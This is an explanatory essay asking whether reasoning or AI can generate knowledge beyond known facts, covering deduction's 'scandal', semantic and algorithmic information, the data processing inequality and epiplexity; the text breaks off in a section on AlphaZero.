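# Whether intelligence can generate new knowledge beyond recombining known facts

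## The claim and the terms it uses

People find things out by reasoning from what they already know and by observing the world or running experiments. Philosophers of science have long asked how far reasoning can go without new observations, and progress in artificial intelligence has made the question practical. If a sufficiently intelligent system could find a cure for a disease by reasoning alone, building that system might be the fastest way to get the cure. Otherwise, the cure would still require laboratory work and clinical trials, however intelligent the system was.

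The investor Clifford Sosin argued in his 2026 essay "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That" that most of the problems that matter are of the waiting kind. His argument is available second-hand. The economics writer Noah Smith quoted its core on his blog Noahpinion in July 2026, and Sébastien summarized it briefly in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*.

Sosin thinks superintelligence is already here. He suggests talking for an hour to Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. Yet he sees only an incremental effect on the world. He explains this by arguing that people hold "a thin scatter of facts about the world", and that reasoning fills the space between them. In some fields that space is well behaved, and AI advances fast. Smith's quotation lists coding, mathematics and most administrative work as examples, and Sébastien's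 summary adds law. But Sosin thinks most of the universe is the behaviour of complex systems, such as living things, materials and economies. To learn about these, even a smarter reasoner has to run the experiment, build the prototype or wait for the trial, so the speed of testing limits the speed of discovery.

Sébastien calls language models interpolators, a term borrowed from mathematics. To interpolate is to estimate a value that lies between measured ones. If a thermometer showed 10°C at eleven o'clock and 14°C at one, a fair guess for noon is 12°C, even without a reading at noon. The guess is good if the temperature rose steadily, but bad if a thunderstorm passed over at noon. The storm can't be inferred from the two readings.

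Sosin still expects AI to have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though not overnight. He rejects one step in the outlook that the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". That step is the claim that the world will change radically very soon after machines far surpass people, with perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. This forecast depends heavily on how fast science can advance when it is limited by experiments.

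### The argument in five premises

Sosin did not number his steps. Laid out in order, with the assumptions behind "fills the space" made explicit, they come to this:

1. Reasoning adds nothing that the known facts do not already fix.
2. So reasoning can only recombine those facts.
3. Reasoning succeeds where solution spaces are smooth and answers are checkable.
4. Complex systems offer neither smoothness nor checkable answers.
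5. So progress on complex systems depends on new data and experiment.

Several of these terms need narrower definitions than their everyday meanings. *Recombination* here means making something new by combining items from a specified set using specified operations, as a child does with a box of bricks. A *solution space* is the set of all candidate answers to a problem: every program that might sort a list, for example, or every molecule that might block a virus. It is *smooth* to the degree that similar candidates have similar quality, so testing one provides evidence about others like it. *Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. Software tests can often be run in seconds, while a clinical trial can take years. A *complex system* has many interacting parts, and its behaviour is hard to calculate from them.

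Premises 1 and 2 make a claim about reasoning in general, and the other three make a claim about which problems reasoning can solve. A person could hold either claim without the other. A biologist might think that reasoning does far more than recombine known facts, and still insist that knowledge of cells has to come from experiments on cells. Someone else might grant that reasoning only recombines, but think that scientists have so far combined only a small fraction of what they know, so that tirelessly recombining the rest could keep producing discoveries in biology for decades.

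Sosin's claim is also narrower than some related ones, because it does not require a ceiling on intelligence itself. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures such a ceiling in posts that Noahpinion reproduces. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher. A reasoner at Chollet's bound would extract nearly all it could from its information. Sosin's reasoner would still lack the facts, however far its intelligence exceeded ours. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, argue that events such as elections involve a good deal of chance, and that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone can. More data would not help much with such forecasts, whereas on Sosin's account a reasoner needs more data.

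Reasoning can be valuable even if there is a limit to what it can discover. Smith takes the idea of diminishing returns to intelligence seriously but still thinks AI could bring huge productivity gains, partly because anyone with enough computers can run more copies of a system, while the supply of human minds depends on birth rates.

### Older relatives

Doubts about whether a machine can produce anything new are older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He asked who could be certain that their own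 original work had not simply grown from a seed that teaching had planted. To the related complaint that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines surprised him frequently. He thought that people who find this odd wrongly assume a mind knows every consequence of a fact as soon as it knows the fact, when it actually has to work those consequences out.

After ChatGPT appeared, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made Turing's point about human originality more bluntly. Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together pieces of text they have seen, with some randomness, and understand none of it. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Notes from the Circus, recounts that Altman replied four days after the launch that he and his readers were stochastic parrots too.

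Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an argument closer to Sosin's. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he used the title as a name for the idea that people can solve problems just by thinking about them smartly enough. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, also on The Technium, defines it as the fallacy that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly was criticizing a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins a few hours later, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days after that receives the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by courier.

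Kelly's objection is almost entirely that the data for such feats do not exist yet and will take time to collect. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how a cell ages just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Even forming the right working hypothesis takes a great many experiments, and experiments on living things take time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly does not think simulations remove the difficulty, because people must test a simulation against the thing it simulates, at that thing's own speed. He accepts that an AI would speed up science. He also accepts that it would ask questions no human would ask, which sets him apart from anyone who thinks machines can only rearrange what they have.

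The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world can come only from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Scott Alexander replies that his worries about AI don't depend on omniscience, only on the observation that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that models will at some point surpass us. The two claims could both be true, since Pinker's is about where knowledge comes from and Alexander's is about whether AI will become more intelligent than humans.

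### Three senses of "new"

Whether reasoning "produces new facts" depends on what counts as new, and people in this debate use the word in at least three ways.

Something can be *new to the reasoner*. You have probably never added 4,817 and 2,965. When you do, you learn that the answer is 7,782, though any pocket calculator would have given it to you.

Something can be *new to everyone*. An unproved theorem already follows from the axioms of mathematics, but no person or machine has found a proof. The Jacobian Conjecture, a 1939 claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another, remained open for 87 years until an AI model disproved it in 2026, as Noahpinion reported. Its falsity followed from the axioms before anyone posed the question, but nobody knew that until the disproof.

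Something can also be *not derivable*, meaning that it does not follow from anything known. The mass of an unmeasured particle is often not derivable. Before physicists at CERN detected the Higgs boson in 2012, the best theory of particle physics predicted that the particle should exist but did not specify its mass. Other measurements had narrowed the range, but physicists had to build a collider and detect the particle to find the actual value. The mass of the Higgs is an *empirical fact*, a truth about the world that requires observation, not just logic, to establish.

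The senses are nested, since anything that does not follow from what is known is also something nobody knows, and anything nobody knows is new to each reasoner who learns it. The sum and the theorem show that the reverse does not hold. Whether something is derivable also depends on what is known at the time. If physicists found a theory that determined the Higgs mass from other known quantities, a later civilisation that had lost the measurement could use it to calculate the mass.

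When Sosin writes that a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts", he most plausibly means facts that can't be derived from known ones. He probably doesn't mean facts that are merely new to someone, since he counts mathematics among the fields where AI does well, and everything a mathematician produces is new in that sense.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

"Reasoning" also covers several kinds of inference. In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the example of a bag of beans to distinguish three of them.

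*Deduction* is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. For example, if all the beans in this bag are white and these beans come from this bag, then these beans are white. Arithmetic and mathematical proof work this way.

*Induction* goes from observed cases to a general rule or to cases not yet observed. If every bean drawn from a bag so far is white, we might infer that all the beans in the bag are white, or at least that the next handful will be. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, since there may be a black bean at the bottom. Inferring the noon temperature in the earlier example is also induction.

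*Abduction* proposes a hypothesis that would explain what someone has observed. For example, someone who sees white beans on a table, and knows that all the beans in a particular bag are white, might suppose that the beans on the table came from that bag. Peirce first called this kind of inference "hypothesis" and later used other names. In his mature account, it begins with a surprising fact. If a certain hypothesis were true, that fact would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Abduction justifies only this suspicion, since the beans may have come from somewhere else, such as a shop.

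Science mostly uses abduction, deduction and induction together. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it (abduction) and calculated from Newton's laws where that planet would have to be (deduction). Astronomers trusted those laws because of their long record of successful predictions (induction). Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain why Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, but that planet did not exist.

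AI researchers have sometimes built the division into their designs. John Sowa's *Crystallizing Theories out of Knowledge Soup* describes a system with two levels. One uses abduction to find relevant chunks in a loose mass of knowledge, the "soup", and assemble them into a consistent theory. The other then uses deduction to prove things within that theory.

The distinction affects what "fix" means in premise 1. Known facts fix the conclusion of a deduction in the strictest sense, because the conclusion cannot be false if the facts are true. They support the conclusion of an induction without guaranteeing it. In abduction, they are usually consistent with several competing explanations.

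### Training a language model

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. It minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. This penalty is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens. WX Blog's *Superintelligence is imminent and model welfare matters more than you think* explains that they save the higher-quality text for the end because later stages have a more direct effect on the final weights.

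After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on worked examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries its own answers and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may be based on the preferences of human raters or the judgement of another AI system. For mathematics and code, it can also come from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one or running a program against tests. With an automatic check, developers don't have to show the model how to reach a good answer. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model gets new facts from the text in its input, which can include web search results, the output of programs it runs and the results of experiments.

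## Whether a deduction says more than its premises

Premise 1, that reasoning adds nothing beyond what the known facts already determine, seems safest for deduction. Philosophers often say that the premises of a valid deduction already "contain" its conclusion. Yet people learn things from proofs. Someone can know Euclid's axioms for years without knowing Pythagoras' theorem, which follows from them.

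Jaakko Hintikka called this puzzle the "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad's description of the unsolved problems of induction as a scandal of philosophy. Duncombe's *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms* sets it out as a short argument. If a deduction is valid, its conclusion is not new. If its conclusion is not new, the deduction is not useful. So no valid deduction is useful. But mathematicians and programmers rely on valid deductions every day, so something in the argument must be wrong.

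### Mill's notebook

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the syllogism begs the question, meaning that it assumes what it is supposed to prove. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, as in "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal." In his view, we can't be sure that all men are mortal unless we are already sure that Socrates is, so the syllogism proves nothing new about him.

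Mill accepted that people reach new truths when they reason in this way. For example, everybody believed that the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive, would die, though nobody had observed it. But Mill thought the discovery came in an earlier step, when people who had known John, Thomas and many others who died inferred by induction that everyone would. "All men are mortal" records that inference, and applying it to the Duke is like looking something up in one's own notebook.

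Edward Buckner, who wrote the Logic Museum commentary, thinks this is a very bad argument. An examiner who has marked a pile of anonymous papers can be certain that every candidate passed without knowing that Susan was a candidate. On learning that she was, the examiner can deduce that she passed. The general premise therefore doesn't assume the conclusion by itself, but the puzzle remains because the two premises together still guarantee that Susan passed. Mill's notebook is also a strange description of mathematics. There are infinitely many prime numbers, so a mathematician who proves something about all of them is not rereading notes on primes that somebody has inspected.

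### Hempel on certainty and content

In 1945, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued that no deduction goes "one iota" beyond the information in its premises. For example, from "this figure is a right triangle" we can deduce "this figure is a triangle", which just repeats part of the premise. Hempel held that every deduction, including every mathematical proof, works this way. In his view, a theorem is never objectively new, though it may be psychologically new because we had not noticed that the axioms implied it.

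D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, explains the appeal of this view. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists whose outlook Hempel largely shared, thought that information about the world comes only from experience, but also that mathematics is certain and no experience could overturn it. These beliefs are compatible if mathematics carries no information. The view also explains why deduction is safe, since a conclusion that repeats part of the premises can't be false if the premises are true.

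*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's objection that if Hempel's account were right, anyone who accepted the axioms of a theory would thereby know all its theorems, and mathematics would be a matter of writing them down. Hintikka criticized the account more harshly, writing that it makes proofs "some sort of intellectual psychoanalysis" that helps patients see what is already before their eyes.

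Hempel's triangle is also an unusually easy case, because the words of the conclusion appear in the premise. Nobody can see Pythagoras' theorem in the axioms just by reading them. "Contain" therefore needs a definition that also covers hard cases.

### Counting what a sentence rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, identified the information in a sentence with the possible states of the world that it rules out. "It will rain and be windy tomorrow" rules out more states than "it will rain tomorrow", so it carries more information. "It will rain or it won't" rules out nothing, so it carries none. They meant this to differ from Claude Shannon's measure of information, which depends on how often signals occur and not on what they mean.

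Suppose *A* is "it will rain tomorrow", *B* is "it will snow tomorrow" and *C* is "the match is off". Each can be true or false whatever the others are, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Consider the argument "*A* or *B*; if *A* then *C*; if *B* then *C*; therefore *C*".

| State | *A* (rain) | *B* (snow) | *C* (match off) | Premises that rule it out | Does *C* rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
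| 1 | true | true | true | none | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | if *A* then *C*; if *B* then *C* | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | none | no |
| 4 | true | false | false | if *A* then *C* | yes |
| 5 | false | true | true | none | no |
| 6 | false | true | false | if *B* then *C* | yes |
| 7 | false | false | true | *A* or *B* | no |
| 8 | false | false | false | *A* or *B* | yes |

Together, the premises rule out five states, and the conclusion rules out four of those five. The premises leave only states 1, 3 and 5, and the match is off in all three, so learning *C* as well rules out nothing further.

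The conclusion of any valid inference rules out only states that the premises already rule out. An inference is valid if the conclusion is true in every state where all the premises are true, so in any state where the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false too.

To turn this into numbers, let *p*(*s*) be the probability of a sentence *s* before any evidence comes in. One of the theory's measures is cont(*s*) = 1 − *p*(*s*). If the eight states are equally probable, the premises together score 5/8 and *C* alone scores 4/8. Writing *P* for the premises taken together, the amount that *C* adds to them is

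cont(*P* and *C*) − cont(*P*) = 5/8 − 5/8 = 0.

The other measure, inf(*s*) = −log₂ *p*(*s*), gives the premises about 1.42 bits and *C* alone 1 bit, and again *C* adds zero to the premises. Unequal probabilities would change the scores, but *C* would still add zero, because "*P* and *C*" is true in exactly the states where *P* is.

This definition makes containment precise, but some of its results are odd. A contradiction rules out every state, so it gets the highest possible score. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and called such a sentence "too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) lists it and the scandal of deduction as the theory's two major philosophical problems.

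"17 × 19 = 323" also scores zero, though Carnap and Bar-Hillel added that in another good sense of "amount of information", the amount might be rather high for some people. Their measure describes what a sentence would convey to an "ideal" receiver, which has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and knows every logical consequence of whatever it has been told. They compared this receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which no actual gas matches. The zero is correct for the ideal receiver, but how well it applies to real reasoners depends on how closely they resemble that receiver.

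### Logical omniscience

The ideal receiver knows all the consequences of what it knows, an ability philosophers call *logical omniscience*. The standard logics of knowledge assume it. In these logics, a reasoner knows a statement if it is true in every state of the world compatible with the reasoner's information. If the premises are true in all those states, so is everything that follows from them.

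D'Agostino uses a bet on a hard sudoku to show how badly this fits real people. The digits printed in the grid logically determine the digit in a certain empty cell. Someone offers to pay you one euro if you name that digit correctly, but you must pay them a million euros if you don't. A logically omniscient player already knows the digit and should accept. You would be sensible to decline unless you had time to solve the puzzle.

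Better notation and faster machines have not closed the gap. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in the *Tractatus* that in a suitable notation we could recognise logical truths by inspecting them. The table of eight states is a notation of that kind, but each additional atomic sentence (one with no smaller sentences inside it, like *A*) doubles the number of rows. A hundred atomic sentences need about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would take some 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods skip most of the rows in many practical cases, but no known method keeps its running time below some fixed power of the problem's length in every case. Whether such a method exists is a form of the P versus NP question, which is still open.

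For richer logics, no program can be logically omniscient, however fast it runs. First-order logic adds "all", "some" and relations between things, so it can express statements such as "every number has a larger one". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that it is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can take any sentence of first-order logic and always answer correctly whether it is a logical truth. If a program were logically omniscient, it could tell us whether any given conclusion followed from what it knew, and we could use it as the algorithm that Church and Turing proved cannot exist.

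A program can work through all possible proofs one by one. If a conclusion follows from the premises, the program will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the search may run forever. No general method can tell whether a search will succeed, even with more speed or memory. So any reasoner that a computer could run, however intelligent, will face questions about what follows from its own knowledge that it cannot yet answer.

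### Attempts to find new content in deduction

Immanuel Kant proposed an answer to the puzzle long before Hempel. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he called a judgement *analytic* if it only states what a concept already contains, as "all bachelors are unmarried" does, and *synthetic* if it adds something to the concept. He called a judgement *a priori* if its truth does not depend on experience. We learn most synthetic truths from experience, but Kant argued that mathematics is both synthetic and a priori. He wrote that thinking of the sum of 7 and 5 is not yet thinking of 12, and that we have to do something more to reach 12, such as counting on our fingers.

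If Kant was right, mathematicians extend our knowledge by thought alone. The Vienna Circle denied that anyone can. Kant's main difficulty is explaining what could make mathematical judgements true if neither experience nor the meanings of words does. He appealed to the way the human mind represents space and time, and thought Euclid's geometry was necessarily true of physical space. But Einstein's general relativity, which observation supports, uses a different geometry.

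Hintikka tried to keep Kant's insight and give it a technical form. He distinguished *depth information*, the ideal receiver's kind, which deduction never increases, from *surface information*, which a computer can calculate and which deduction can increase. Surface information grows when a step brings a new individual into the argument. For example, to prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, we draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. The proof depends on this line, which was not part of the original triangle.

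The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected in 2008 that Hintikka's account covers too few deductions. It counts only some arguments about relations, such as "*x* is a parent of *y*", as informative. Arguments that use only properties, such as the one about Socrates, would still count as uninformative, as would arguments that join whole sentences with "or" and "if", such as the one about the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hintikka's attempt technically heroic but ultimately unsuccessful. Hintikka accepted that arguments like the one about the match carry no new information, since a mechanical procedure can settle them. But the procedure may take 40 trillion years, which is too long to be of practical use.

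D'Agostino and Floridi rank an inference by how much *virtual information* it needs, meaning assumptions that the premises don't supply and that the reasoner makes temporarily. Inferences at depth 0 need none. For example, if we know "*A* or *B*" and know that *A* is false, we can conclude *B* from the premises alone. Similarly, we can conclude *C* from "if *A* then *C*" and *A*.

The argument about the match can't be completed with steps like these. To get anything out of "it will rain or snow", we would have to know that one of the two won't happen. To use "if it rains, the match is off", we would have to know that it will rain or that the match is on. We know none of this, so at depth 0 we are stuck. To go on, we have to suppose something:

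1. Suppose that it will rain. Then the second premise tells us that the match is off.
2. Suppose instead that it won't rain. Then by the first premise it will snow, and by the third the match is off.
3. The match is off either way, so we can drop the supposition and keep the conclusion.

This inference has depth 1. An inference has depth 2 if we need to make a supposition inside another supposition, and so on. In easy sudoku steps, the digits already in the grid determine the next one, while in harder puzzles the player makes a supposition by pencilling in a guess and seeing where it leads.

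D'Agostino and Floridi relate depth to computing time. If *n* is the length of the problem, a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows at depth *k* in a time that grows no faster than *n*²ᵏ⁺². Doubling the length multiplies that limit by 4 at depth 0, by 16 at depth 1 and by 64 at depth 2. The task stays manageable at any fixed depth, but no fixed depth captures every valid inference. On their account, depth-0 inferences are uninformative, and the rest are more informative the deeper they are.

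D'Agostino and Floridi acknowledge that the ranking depends on a choice of definition. We could also count an inference as depth 0 if supposing its conclusion false leads to a contradiction by basic steps alone. The match argument would then have depth 0, because if the match is on, it won't rain and it won't snow, which contradicts the first premise. They reject this definition because inferences that pass its test don't always chain together. The step from some premises to *P* and the step from those premises plus *P* to *Q* can both pass when the step from the premises alone to *Q* fails. They grant that someone who doesn't mind this could prefer the definition.

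The length of a deduction also doesn't affect its depth in the hierarchy. One of their depth-0 examples takes eleven steps from seven premises, and a chain of a thousand basic steps would also have depth 0. They defend this by saying that a computer can find such conclusions quickly. But the conclusion could still be new to a person who had not worked through the chain.

### Usefulness and the choice of steps

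Duncombe instead denies that a deduction needs a new conclusion to be useful. Aristotle taught a method that starts with the conclusion and looks for premises. To argue that every biologist is a scholar, we list what all biologists are (rational, human, scientists) and which groups consist entirely of scholars (geneticists, physicists, scientists), then look for a term on both lists. "Scientist" is on both, which gives the argument "all scientists are scholars; all biologists are scientists; therefore all biologists are scholars". We started with the conclusion and gained a reason for it. This describes much real work, including the search for a proof of something mathematicians have long believed, but it doesn't cover proofs whose results surprise everyone.

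Deduction also takes skill, which is easy to overlook if we say that premises "contain" their conclusions. Hintikka points out in *Socratic Epistemology* that rules of inference specify which conclusions we may draw without making a mistake, but not which ones to draw, just as the rules of chess don't explain how to play well. Two reasoners with the same premises and rules can therefore end up knowing very different things.

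### Which kinds of novelty deduction can produce

Deduction can easily produce conclusions that are new to the reasoner. Because neither people nor machines know everything that follows from what they already know, it can also produce conclusions that are new to everyone, such as the disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture and other recent results by AI systems. But any conclusion deduced from known facts was already derivable from them.

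Premise 1 is therefore true of deduction if "fix" means ruling out every state in which the conclusion is false. But deduction would leave our knowledge unchanged only if we already knew everything that the known facts imply.

This kind of discovery also happens outside mathematics. Suppose that a forecaster knows it will rain or snow tomorrow, the groundskeeper knows that rain would stop the match, and the referee knows that snow would. None of them can tell that the match is off until somebody puts the three facts together. They would then learn an empirical fact without making a new observation. They would still need the forecast, which logic alone could not have given them.

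## Whether computing can create information

Premise 1 covers every kind of reasoning, not just deduction. Even if deduction can't go beyond its premises, perhaps induction can, or abduction, or whatever a neural network does to get from a question to an answer. A theorem in information theory covers all these cases because it applies to any procedure that takes in data and produces a result.

### The data processing inequality

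Claude Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. Someone about to toss a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty about the result. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, because heads is a good guess. The *mutual information* between *X* and *W*, written I(*X*;*W*), is the average amount by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*.

Suppose a valve inside a sealed machine is equally likely to be open or shut, and call its state *W*. A sensor reports the state correctly 90% of the time, and *X* is its reading. Before the reading, the operator has one bit of uncertainty about the valve. Afterwards the operator can be 90% sure of its state, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so *X* carries 0.53 bits about *W*.

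Now let someone process the reading in any way they like, and call the result *Y*. They may use random numbers and a computer of any size, but they can't check the valve again. The *data processing inequality* then holds:

I(*Y*;*W*) ≤ I(*X*;*W*)

A million copies of the reading still carry only 0.53 bits in total. If a clerk miscopies one reading in ten, a copy is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A program can at most preserve the original 0.53 bits.

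This follows because *Y* can depend on the valve only through *X*. Anyone who already has *X* therefore learns nothing more about the valve from *Y*, so *X* and *Y* together carry exactly as much information about the valve as *X* alone. *Y* can't carry more than the pair, so it can't carry more than *X*.

A second sensor does help. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The two agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time, which leaves about 0.1 bits of uncertainty. In the other 18% of cases they disagree, and the operator has even odds, which is one full bit of uncertainty. On average about 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain, so the two readings together carry about 0.74 bits, and the 0.21 bits added by the second reading come from measuring the valve again.

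The same limit applies to research data. Physicists often rotate or reflect images of galaxies to give a neural network more examples to learn from. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) points out that these extra images can help the network but add no evidence about galaxies. A larger model also cannot recover information that the detector never recorded.

For science as a whole, *X* is everything anyone has recorded and the theories they use to interpret it. The ceiling is the information *X* contains about *W*, which may be far more than anyone has extracted so far.

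The inequality also allows lucky guesses. A program that always prints "open" is right about the valve half the time. Its output carries zero bits about the valve because the program would print the same thing if the valve were shut. The output therefore gives no reason to believe the valve is open, even when it is. A scientific hypothesis can likewise be true before any data support it.

### The shortest program

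Mutual information depends on probabilities, and it is hard to assign a probability to a particular book or genome. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others found a measure that works for single objects. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*.

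A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. So do the first million binary digits of π. Most strings have no such short program. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the chance that a program even ten bits shorter than the record can print it is below one in a thousand.

For any computable procedure *f*,

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*.

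A computer can print *f*(*x*) by running the shortest program for *x* and feeding its output to the shortest program for *f*. The constant *c* covers the instructions for joining the two. The formula doesn't include running time, so if the input and the procedure each take 1,000 bits to describe, the output can't have a complexity much above 2,000 bits, even if the procedure runs for a century.

Leonid Levin proved a counterpart of the data processing inequality for this measure in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, an article from 1984. He defined the information that two strings share as

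I(*x*:*y*) = K(*x*) + K(*y*) − K(*x*,*y*),

which is the number of bits we save by describing them together. Processing *x* with a fixed program can't raise this by more than a constant. Processing it with coin tosses can raise it by luck, but the chance of a gain shrinks exponentially with the size of the gain. Levin compares the attempt to torturing an uninformed witness, who can reveal nothing about the crime.

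He also proposed a postulate about the physical world. In one example, he predicted that the library of all mathematical publications shares almost no information with the set of all true statements of arithmetic shorter than ten billion symbols. The library contains many true statements, but a short program that lists proofs would eventually print the proved ones too. If the postulate is right, human insight doesn't get around the limit either.

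Gregory Chaitin's theorem of 1974 is that for every formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, there is a number *L* such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above *L*, even though nearly all long strings do. The proof uses a program that searches all the theory's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity above, say, a million bits, and then prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms and rules, which might take a few thousand bits. If its search ever succeeded, a program of a few thousand bits would have printed a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. So the search never succeeds, provided that the theory proves no falsehoods. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that *L* is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models encode terabytes.

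These results make premise 1 look very strong. On both measures, a computer that receives no new input can rearrange or lose information, but it can add at most the few bits of its own program.

### What computing costs

Both measures ignore how long a program takes to run. Levin acknowledges that most of his article ignores speed, but he briefly notes that finding a shortest program by exhaustive search takes exponential time. He also describes a variant of complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

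Cryptography depends on this difference. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. No test that runs in polynomial time (a time below some fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. In Shannon's sense the output contains 256 bits of uncertainty, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of a short program. But it looks like a million coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have the seed and has only a realistic amount of time. Cryptographers assume that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP.

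A pseudorandom generator creates only apparent randomness, which teaches nobody anything, but factoring a number gives an answer people want. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and a few minutes of trial division shows that they are 83 and 97. Because the number determines its prime factors, someone who has it has no uncertainty about them on Shannon's measure. The factors also add almost nothing on Kolmogorov's measure, since a short program can find them by trying every divisor. Both measures give the same result for the product of two 300-digit primes. A laptop can multiply those primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let today's computers recover them from the product within a human lifetime. Anyone who found them would have gained something that neither measure counts.

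In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that does register it, called *predictive V-information*. V is a limited family of prediction methods, such as all those that run fast enough. The V-information that *X* carries about *W* is how much seeing *X* improves the best prediction of *W* by methods in V. If V contains only fast methods, a large product carries almost no V-information about its factors. Grosso and colleagues explain that processing can increase V-information. Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits the time for running a prediction method but not the time for finding one. They also want to measure how much structure a learner picks up, whereas V-information depends only on how unpredictable the data remain.

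### Epiplexity

Their own measure is *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". It starts from the problem of sending data to a colleague in as few bits as possible. We can send a program that assigns a probability to every possible data set, then use those probabilities to encode the actual data. Data to which the program gives probability *p* take about log₂(1/*p*) bits, the same penalty that language models are trained to minimise. A longer program is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the data than its extra length adds.

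Let *T* be a limit on the number of steps the program may take to calculate a probability or generate a sample. Among all programs within the limit, let *P*\* be the one that minimises the expected total length

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the data *X*. The epiplexity is the length of the winning program, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the cost of the data that remains:

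S_T(*X*) = |*P*\*| and H_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)].

Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that gives every string the same probability, and their time-bounded entropy is one bit per toss. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial-time observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy as coin tosses.

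Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice epiplexity is estimated from how a neural network's loss falls during training. If the loss drops at once or never drops, there was little to learn. A long, steady fall means the network kept learning structure. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. A stricter method trains a second network on the output of the first. It typically takes two to ten times as long and gives smaller figures, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

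### AlphaZero and the cellular automata

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games. It was given the rules, which fit into a few hundred bytes, and improved by playing against itself. The resulting network has tens of millions of parameters, and chess players have learned from its games. Yet by Kolmogorov's bound the network contains hardly any information, because a short program with a short random seed reproduces it.

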